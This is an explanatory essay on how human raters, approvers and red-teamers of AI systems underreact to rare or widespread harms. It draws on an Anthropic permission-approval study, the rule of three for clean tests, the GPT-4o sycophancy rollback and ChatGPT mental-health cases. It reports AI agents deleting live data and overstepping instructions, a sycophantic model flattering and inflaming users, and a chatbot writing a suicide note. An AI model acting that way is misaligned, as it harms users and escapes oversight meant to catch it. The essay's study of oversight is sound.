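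*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests another cause. The researchers had 60 people search 1,420 images each for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, rarity explained little of the difference in misses. They still think rarity probably has some direct effect, because in some analyses the statistical models with and without a direct effect fitted about equally well. They could not assign mind wandering at random, as they did rarity, so something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

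### Harms rarer than the experiments cover

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of images. An AI system may do serious harm once in a million answers, and very few studies test targets nearly that rare. The closest evidence comes from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The players saw plenty of other illegal items, so they had reason to keep looking. Similarly, a rater who regularly finds insults and bad medical advice could still miss a rare and much more dangerous kind of answer.

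In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million harm, a thousand raters would together see a harmful answer about every two days. If they recognised only 27 per cent of these, they would report about one a week. Inattention makes little difference for a single rater, because that rater almost never sees a harmful answer.

Asking several raters to check the same answer helps less if their mistakes overlap. If three raters each miss 30 per cent of harmful answers independently, all three will miss the same answer less than 3 per cent of the time. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions, with the same long runs of harmless cases, tend to make the same mistakes. If all three miss exactly the same answers, together they still miss 30 per cent.

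### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic published the most direct evidence on people overseeing AI in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment with a coding agent that asked their permission as it went along. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

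The human overseers blocked the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of this table can be calculated.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. Adding the testers' review to the check would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

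Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

This decline is the best evidence so far for approval fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure. If testers had kept blocking 17 per cent of the commands, as they did early on, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, and about 874 would still have got through. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests. They may have arrived with a habit of approving everything, failed to understand the command, or not cared.

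The decline itself is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures of 17 and 5 per cent come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the swap happened. If it didn't, testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest, and they might have blocked few commands at any point in the session. Anthropic also does not give the number of testers behind each figure, so readers cannot work out how much of the difference could be chance.

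#### Whether the testers had failed to notice

The testers had no stake in the code, so a tester could have read the command, realised that it could only damage a practice environment, and approved it to get on with the job. That would be neither inattention nor numbing. Anthropic does not report asking testers afterwards what they had approved, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

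Some evidence suggests that having a stake would not have helped them. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed many cancers in what they believed were real patients. Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Those users had their own work at risk, but they also chose which mode to use, and the ones who chose manual approval may have been doing more dangerous work.

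Anthropic had an interest in the human approvers doing badly, because it announced the study together with its decision to make the automated check the default. It also left out how often the testers and the automated check blocked harmless requests during the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic's earlier tests of the check's first version partly fill this gap. The check blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but allowed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude had really overstepped its instructions. Some of those 52 were in the test set because an employee had refused to approve them, so attentive people do catch such actions. Anthropic conceded at the time that for someone who reviews every action carefully, the check was "arguably a regression".

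The study cannot show scope neglect, because the experimenters did not vary the size of the harm. It is unknown whether testers would have blocked a command more often if it would harm a million people instead of ten.

### What high approval rates show

The 97 per cent approval rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of inattention on its own, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39 per cent of plans when Claude presents them before starting work, but only 3 per cent of individual requests. They are clearly willing to refuse Claude when they have read what it proposes.

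However, plans come up less often than permission requests, and a user may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, rather than because they see a danger. The gap therefore fits the attention view but doesn't show how many of the approved requests should have been refused.

Many users also avoid the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. Some of them may have shifted their attention from individual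 requests to the work as a whole, which could be sensible.

Other users may just want to get their work done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem comes partly from asking the same person to pursue their own goal and watch for danger at the same time. They also expect it to get worse with use, because people who delegate more work to agents get less practice at the skills they need to notice mistakes. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation.

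Even a user who pays close attention may not see the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had switched approval requests off, in many cases to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the request didn't give them enough information (some reports fall into both groups). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Some of Anthropic's testers may likewise have read a command closely without grasping what it would do. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous, but the danger may not have been clear to all 1,053 testers.

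Inattention and incomprehension both stop an overseer from recognising a harm, so the overseer can't react to its size. Having an agent refer fewer actions to a person would help with inattention, but it would do little for someone who can't tell what a command does.

### When harmful cases become rarer

Rarity can also make people stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end. The researchers then reduced this share to 6 per cent for some students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

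The same thing happened when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when they told students to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students made the shift smaller but did not remove it.

In the experiment closest to AI oversight, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. When unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, students began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved earlier.

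If raters behave like these students, they will become stricter about borderline answers as models become safer. Developers who train models on the raters' scores would then teach the models to refuse more harmless requests. This increasing strictness is hard to reconcile with the simple view that overseers underreact more and more as harm becomes rarer.

Stricter labelling doesn't make raters more sensitive to the size of a harm. A rater who starts to label slightly rude answers as harmful gives them the same label as instructions for a weapon. The scores can therefore become even less closely related to how much harm an answer could do.

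The low-prevalence effect and Levari and colleagues' result seem to conflict, since rarity makes people less willing to report targets in the first and more willing in the second. Feedback explains much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity raised people's thresholds for reporting a target more when they were told after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. Levari and colleagues gave no feedback, and in other experiments of this kind, rarity made people more willing to report targets without feedback and less willing with it. This reversal is much less reliable in search tasks, where removing feedback usually only weakens or eliminates the low-prevalence effect.

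AI overseers get different amounts of feedback. Raters rarely learn whether an answer they scored went on to hurt anyone, so they may drift towards strictness. But some companies mix in test items with known answers and tell raters how they did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that the mix of these items can change how common harm seems to raters, even when its true frequency stays the same. Approvers see nothing go wrong after most approvals. This misleading feedback probably teaches them to expect no harm, as the feedback in the search experiments did.

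### People who see harmful material every day

Red-teamers and content moderators see harmful material often, unlike raters who almost never see a harmful answer. In one of Levari and colleagues' experiments, students became less willing to call a borderline dot blue when the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 per cent. A red-teamer who spends all day producing terrible answers may similarly come to see a moderately bad one as fine. The experiment involved just 22 students and no harmful material, so it is only a reason to check for such a shift in red-teamers.

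The evidence about how this work affects people's feelings is better. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said their work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement does not prove their claim, but survey evidence is consistent with it. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) reports a survey of 213 moderators in which those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. If exposure simply dulled people's feelings, the most exposed moderators should have been the least distressed. The survey may understate the harm, since moderators who found the work unbearable had probably left.

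But distress and numbness can occur together. Emotional detachment is a common symptom of post-traumatic stress, and a moderator may be upset by the job as a whole while feeling little about the next post. The survey also did not test whether distressed moderators make different decisions. They might remove more borderline material because it upsets them, or look at it less closely to protect themselves.

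There is less evidence on red-teamers. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, relied on informal feedback, which suggested that their red-teamers enjoyed the work and felt it had a purpose. Findings about moderators may not apply to red-teamers, who can choose what to attempt and succeed when a model fails, while moderators have to review whatever arrives. It is still unknown whether months of red-teaming change how serious a given failure seems.

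### Separating inattention from numbing

An improved version of Anthropic's study could test the attention view against the numbing view. The experimenters would vary how many people the dangerous command could hurt, for example by having it delete the medical records of 1,000 or 100,000 patients, and keep the wording otherwise the same. They would randomise when the command appeared. Half the testers would approve requests as usual. The other half would see a notice just before the dangerous command, with instructions to read the next request closely and describe what it would do.

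Blocking the command would also have to burden the tester in some way. Otherwise, everyone who noticed the danger would block it at either size, and the experiment couldn't measure the effect of scale. The experimenters could instead ask how many minutes of extra unpaid work a tester would accept to prevent the deletion, with no upper limit on the answer. They would ask testers who were approving commands as usual only if those testers blocked the command, and would count those who approved it as accepting no extra work.

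| | Testers approving as usual | Testers who have just read and described the command |
|---|---|---|
| If attention is the main problem | Few block it, at either size | Most block it, and they accept far more work to protect 100,000 patients than 1,000 |
| If numbing is the main problem | Those who block it accept about the same work at either size | They still accept about the same work at either size |

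Asking testers to describe the command would also let the experimenters analyse separately those who misunderstood it. The patients would have to be fictional, so testers might accept less work than they would for real patients, but that should matter less for the comparison between the two sizes.

The deciding result is how the attentive testers respond to the number of patients. If people who have just explained that a command would delete 100,000 patients' records will do no more to stop it than they would for 1,000, inattention can't be the reason. If they will do far more, while testers working as usual approve both commands, then the usual testers were able to respond to scale but weren't paying attention.

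## Whether people who rate single answers can see harm that lies in the total

If people respond weakly to scale only because they overlook failures, the weak response should disappear once every failure is easy to see. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) describes three experiments that come close to testing this.

Müller recruited 99 laypeople, 33 for each of three experiments, through a university in Dresden. Their average age was about 28. They played auditors of an AI meant to detect people near railway tracks, as a driverless train would need to. There was no real AI. Müller took 48 sequences of ten still images from railway videos and put red patches over the people the AI had supposedly detected, leaving some people unmarked. Participants saw each original image beside the marked one and scored the AI's performance on it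 from 0 to 100. They then scored the whole sequence and explained that score in writing.

### Scores that fall once and then level off

The table gives the average score for whole sequences. Experiment 1 combines misses of people who were easy to see and people who were hard to see. Experiment 2 combines misses and false alarms, in which the AI marked an object as a person. Experiment 3 combines misses with and without an accompanying false alarm.

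| Images with a mistake | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| 2 of 10 | 69 | 77 | 74 |
| 3 of 10 | 56 | 71 | 67 |
| 4 to 9 of 10 | 56 | 71 | 68 |
| All 10 | 58 | 68 | 63 |

The only statistically reliable drop in ratings was between two affected images and more than two. Relative to the score for flawless work, raters deducted between a third and a half more points for three affected images than for two, which is close to proportional. But for ten images they deducted only about one and a half times as many points as for two, an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3. A proportional deduction would have been five times as large. The scale had room for that in Experiment 2 but not in Experiments 1 and 3, and raters left more than half of the scale unused in all three.

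These raters had a good reason to pay little attention to the number of affected images. Another affected image usually meant that the AI had missed the same people for longer, and once it has missed someone long enough for a train to hit them, seven more images don't add a victim. When a chatbot repeats a mistake, it usually does so with someone new. Müller's result is therefore worrying for AI oversight only if raters in cases like this also notice that a failure occurred but pay little attention to how often.

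Raters may have reacted less to a mistake when it was added to another. A false alarm alone lowered the AI's score by about 16 points in Experiment 2, but adding one to a miss in Experiment 3 lowered it by only about six more. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, but the pattern resembles the flattening curve that Slovic proposed for reactions to deaths.

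#### People present and people missed

The AI also scored higher when more people were in the scene. When it missed someone who was hard to see, it scored between 51 and 62 across the three experiments if nobody else was there, and between 76 and 82 if five to seven people were present. Raters may have judged the AI by the share of people it found, as the students in the refugee-camp studies seem to have judged aid programmes. That share is zero when the AI misses the only person in view, but five-sixths when it misses one person in six.

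However, Müller analysed the number of people present, not the number missed. Some sequences had more than one unmarked person, but the analysis doesn't separate them. It therefore can't show whether raters would punish an AI more for missing five people than for missing one, as a test of scope neglect must. The pattern also didn't hold for groups of eight or more, where scores fell back to between 58 and 66. Müller points out that these large groups were often in danger, for instance because they were crossing the tracks.

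Danger had the strongest effect. When the AI missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train, it scored between 36 and 45, compared with 80 to 85 when it missed someone far away and off the tracks. Yet Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger and that its only task was to detect people.

This is hard to reconcile with a general numbness among raters, because they cared a great deal about how bad the outcome might be when they could see it in the picture. But it doesn't show that frightening harms get too much weight, since someone standing in front of a train is also more *likely* to die than someone far from the tracks. The raters may have been responding sensibly to expected harm, even though they had been asked about something else. To find probability neglect, Müller would have had to vary the chance of a collision separately from its severity.

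#### One score for the whole, or many scores averaged

Müller's participants judged a flawed sequence of images more harshly as a whole than image by image. In Experiment 1, they gave sequences with easily visible misses a score of 54 as a whole, but their scores for the ten individual images averaged 69. In all three experiments, the gap was between 5 and 15 points for every type of mistake, and there was no such gap for flawless sequences.

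Averages dilute occasional failures. Suppose a rater gives 95 to every harmless answer and 0 to every harmful one. If one answer in ten is harmful, the average falls to 85.5, which anyone would notice, but if only one in a million is, it stays at 94.9999. A developer comparing two models by their average scores would see no difference between one that injures 2,000 people a day and one that injures nobody, even if the rater read every answer with perfect attention and cared about each victim equally.

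Raters might do better if they judged a large batch as a whole, as Müller's participants did with ten images. But those participants could keep all ten images in mind, which nobody can do with a million answers.

Müller notes that experts might have rated the AI differently, since railway specialists may care even more about danger and AI specialists may be more aware of what the system can do. But Müller doubts that training would make auditors immune to bias.

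### What the scales ask

Raters and red-teamers can report only what their form lets them record. ChatGPT's users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether answers to people in distress were desirable or undesirable. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used automated judges in 2026 to check simulated conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. In Anthropic's early red-teaming research, Ganguli and colleagues asked red-teamers to score from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the model misbehave.

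All four scales describe a single answer or conversation, and none accounts for how many users would receive something similar. They are only examples, and other developers' scales may well do so. Software security has long done this, for example in Microsoft's old DREAD scheme for ranking vulnerabilities, which has "affected users" as one of its five factors. A security engineer can often look up how many customers run the faulty program, but a rater who sees one bad answer has no comparable figure, because the number of victims depends on how often the model gives such answers and how many people ask for them.

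It is therefore reasonable to leave the number of people harmed off a rater's form, as long as somebody else considers it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but it applies to decisions about whole models. The approvers who use it depend on reports from people whose forms had no place for a count.

Scores on such short scales also can't show whether raters are numb to widespread harm, since a common fault and a rare one may both get the lowest score.

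### How much a clean test rules out

A red-teamer who gets a model to fail has learned something definite. One who tries many times without success has learned less than it seems, and a short calculation gives the limit. If a model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

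$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows what it implies for a system that gives two billion answers a day, if we assume for now that attempts in testing resemble ordinary use.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
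|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1 in 240 | 8.3 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | 600,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 6,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2,000 |

Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million attempts without a failure. A person making one attempt a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Real tests usually rule out less than the formula suggests, because the attempts aren't independent. If Claude always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the Trajectory Labs test contains only 72 independent attempts instead of 720, and the limit rises from 1 in 240 to about 1 in 24.

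Red-teamers have a great advantage over raters because they look for the conditions under which a model is most likely to fail, rather than sampling ordinary use. Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary conversations but once in 100 when someone uses a certain trick. A red-teamer who thinks of the trick will probably see a failure within 300 attempts. But they can't say how many ordinary users will be harmed, since that depends on how many of them happen to use it.

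None of the four views explains why a red-teamer would miss such rare failures. One who fully felt the harm of 2,000 daily injuries and never lost concentration would still find no failures in the same 720 attempts. Stronger feelings would help only if they led the red-teamer, or whoever sets the budget, to run more tests. Automated attacks can make millions of attempts, and some researchers forecast rare failures from much smaller tests.

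An approver who reads "no failures in 720 attempts" as "it doesn't fail" makes the same error of judgment as Hertwig's students, who stopped sampling too soon. The approver could avoid this if the report gave the upper limit on the failure rate next to the zero.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, in April 2025, the people who approve changes to ChatGPT had to weigh favourable test results for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, against the unease of a few colleagues. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

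Ratings of single answers helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up on a flattering answer accurately records that the user liked it, but it can't show what weeks of such answers might do to that user, or to the small fraction of users who are close to a breakdown.

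Three kinds of evidence reached the approvers before release:

- OpenAI's standard tests, which measured things like mathematics, coding and chat performance, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare them with the rest, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

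The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI says that the experts did not explicitly flag it either, and that some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. But three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the release. The two accounts may describe different groups of testers, or the concern may never have entered the formal record.

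OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, users' reactions had made it clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

#### Which view the update supports

This case does little to support the numbing view. Nobody seems to have told the approvers how many people the update might harm, so they had no large number to be numb to. Slovic's account also predicts that a vivid personal impression will outweigh a statistic. Here the experts had the impression and the users supplied the statistics, and the approvers followed the statistics. One could reply that the approvers had never felt the experts' unease themselves, and that good news about a product also stirs feeling. Finucane's experiments on benefits and perceived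 risk would fit this reply, but neither account shows what the approvers felt.

The attention view explains part of it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't built a release test for it. Several people who talked to the model noticed that something was off, so individual inattention was not the main problem. The failure came later, when approvers decided how much weight to give those observations.

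Some evidence also suggests that frightening harms draw attention away from others. OpenAI says its release-blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and that it also checked its most advanced models for risks such as biological weapons. Its process for general behaviour was less formal. This is what one would expect if the company chose which harms to test for by how frightening they were. However, a company could also reasonably start with dangers that might kill thousands, and those are easier to define than flattery.

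A fourth explanation, outside psychology, is that an approver can judge a harm correctly and still release the product because the company rewards growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by then the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success, and that users of the new version were more likely to return each day.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It had expected this launch to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". With 500 million weekly users, small changes to each conversation can add up to a large one.

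OpenAI restored the earlier version quickly because the flattery was obvious to almost everyone. But that version was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time, and it stayed in use. The *Times* later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, but they do suggest that a mild fault that annoys everyone gets a faster response than a severe one that affects very few, because the mild fault produces complaints within hours.

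### From a share of users to a head count

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

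The company gave percentages without a total number of users, so readers had to supply one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries used 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million in February 2026. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, from the Chinese technology site DoNews, cites Bloomberg for a figure of more than 1.2 billion by December.

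| Weekly users | Signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million (late 2025) | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| 900 million (February 2026) | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
| 1.2 billion (December 2026) | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

The last two rows assume that the shares haven't changed since October 2025, which is uncertain because OpenAI has since changed its models and people who joined later may differ from earlier users. There seems to be no newer estimate. OpenAI gave no new shares when it discussed the subject again in May 2026, and *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public, still used 0.15 per cent that August.

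These are counts of people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been just as distressed without it, and some probably got useful help. The two columns also overlap, because one person can show both kinds of sign. The figures are weekly, so 1.2 million people a week could mean anywhere from 1.2 million people a year, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each time.

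Small errors in detection can also distort the shares. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If the true share is 0.07 per cent, the detector will flag about 0.16 per cent of users, and six in ten of those will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. Some mental health professionals told the *Times* that the company may be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures can be right, because people prone to delusional thinking are a much broader group than those who show signs of an emergency in a particular week.

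With shares this low, the A/B test of the GPT-4o update could easily have missed an effect on mental health even if OpenAI had looked for one. Suppose 10,000 people used the new version for a week and 10,000 used the old one, and the new version doubled the share with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.14 per cent. There would be about 14 cases in the first group and seven in the second, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Among 500 million users, the same doubling would mean 350,000 more people with these signs each week.

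#### Rare by share, common by count

OpenAI calls these conversations "extremely rare", and Altman wrote of "a very small percentage of users". Both descriptions are accurate, but they express the problem as a share, which makes it sound much smaller than a count of 1.2 million people does. The experiments on lives saved suggest that the choice between share and count matters to readers. Nobody has published a test of whether it mattered inside OpenAI, where staff presumably knew how many users the company had.

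OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is not rare by the standards of AI risk. A rater who read 500 randomly chosen messages a day would see one about every four days, compared with once in eight years for the one-in-a-million harm. Sampling limits therefore can't explain why the company was slow to see the scale of the problem.

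Hill and Valentino-DeVries offer a simpler explanation, that OpenAI wasn't looking for these harms. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and material that sexually exploits children, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. This strongly supports the attention view, but as it applies to an organisation more than to a tired individual, because a more alert investigator would have found more of what OpenAI was already searching for, such as fraud.

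However, some people at OpenAI had noticed the danger years earlier. In about 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". As with the GPT-4o update, an individual saw the problem but the organisation did not act on it in time.

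#### Harm spread over one person's conversations

A rater who sees one answer can also miss harm that builds up over a single user's conversations. NPR's report describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her family and therapist, and the log of their exchanges ran to nearly 1,800 pages. A rater would probably have scored some of the replies well. The chatbot told her she was brave to speak about it, advised her to seek professional help and gave her a crisis line number. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

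NPR shared the log with the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. A rater who saw only one reply would have had no reason to mark it down for that. Rottenberg's mother believes that confiding in the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If she is right, a long series of acceptable answers can do harm that rating them one at a time would not reveal.

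OpenAI has partly accepted this point. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a message can look harmless on its own but worrying in light of earlier ones. The company now has a model write short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. On difficult internal tests in which the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 39 per cent.

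#### What changed after the estimates

OpenAI said that by the time it published the estimates, an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on self-harm and suicide by about 65 per cent in real use, compared with the August version. If ChatGPT's audience then grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion and people used it as before, the total number of such responses would still fall by almost half. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

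Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on hard cases found a more modest improvement, with 52 per cent fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm and 39 per cent fewer about other serious mental health problems. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even experts paying close attention often differ about a single answer. Their results are weak evidence of how common bad answers are in ordinary use, because OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

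Independent evidence from August 2026 supports the same conclusion. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from several developers. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for a group of older models that included GPT-4o. They almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, but some still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death.

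OpenAI responded to harm on this scale once it had measured it. That counts against a strong version of the numbing view, in which large numbers leave people unmoved. It doesn't show that the response was proportional, because there is no comparable case in which OpenAI found a tenth or ten times as many people in distress. Lawsuits and press coverage of individual deaths were also pushing the company to act, and identified victims may have influenced it more than the percentages did. The company was also under commercial pressure to do less. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo with a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

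People still review some of the most serious conversations. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if a small team of trained reviewers finds a serious safety concern. The team's size could limit how much it can review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Such reviewers may care deeply and still reach a message too late.

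Alerts to parents have also had problems. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is supposed to notify parents of dangerous conversations. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, but received no alerts. OpenAI replied that the link can take hours to activate and that most of the tests had probably ended before then, according to a Reuters story carried in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). The testers answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered any alerts.

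The rule behind the 3/*n* limit also applies to this test. If 13 valid and independent attempts produce no alert, the true chance of a prompt alert is at most about 21 per cent. If OpenAI is right about most of the accounts and only six attempts were valid, the chance could be as high as 39 per cent, which would still be poor for a safety feature. A dozen or so attempts are therefore enough to detect a safeguard that usually fails. If all 13 attempts had produced an alert, the testers could have ruled out only failure rates above about 21 per cent.

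## Whether sensitivity to scale can be raised

Overseers who know how many people a harm affects may still respond weakly to the number. Psychologists and economists have tried to strengthen that response by presenting numbers differently, changing how they ask about them, and training people. Most of their participants were donors, survey respondents or government officials, so how useful a method is for AI oversight depends partly on how closely its experiments resemble an overseer's job. Toma and Bell's experiments come closest, because they studied federal officials who deal with evidence about public programmes at work.

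### What officials would pay for a programme

Toma and Bell surveyed 191 employees of 22 US government agencies in 2021. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would still be worth funding. The options ran from less than $1,000 to $1 billion, a range wide enough for answers to be proportional to scale.

The researchers randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved something valuable in itself or only a step towards it. They multiplied these together to get a total benefit in person-years. For example, if a programme gets an extra 10 per cent of a million people to click on an advert for a health group, and 1 in 100 of those who click joins for a year, the benefit is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years of membership.

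Without help, the officials had an elasticity of 0.33 (90 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.45), according to *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey. A representative sample of 500 Americans had an elasticity of 0.21, although the difference could be due to chance.

The officials weren't more sensitive than the public to the number of people affected. Their elasticity for that feature alone was 0.24, compared with the public's 0.32. They did better overall because they paid more attention to how long the effects lasted and to the type of outcome. Professional experience may therefore help an approver judge a harm without making them more sensitive to how many people it would hurt.

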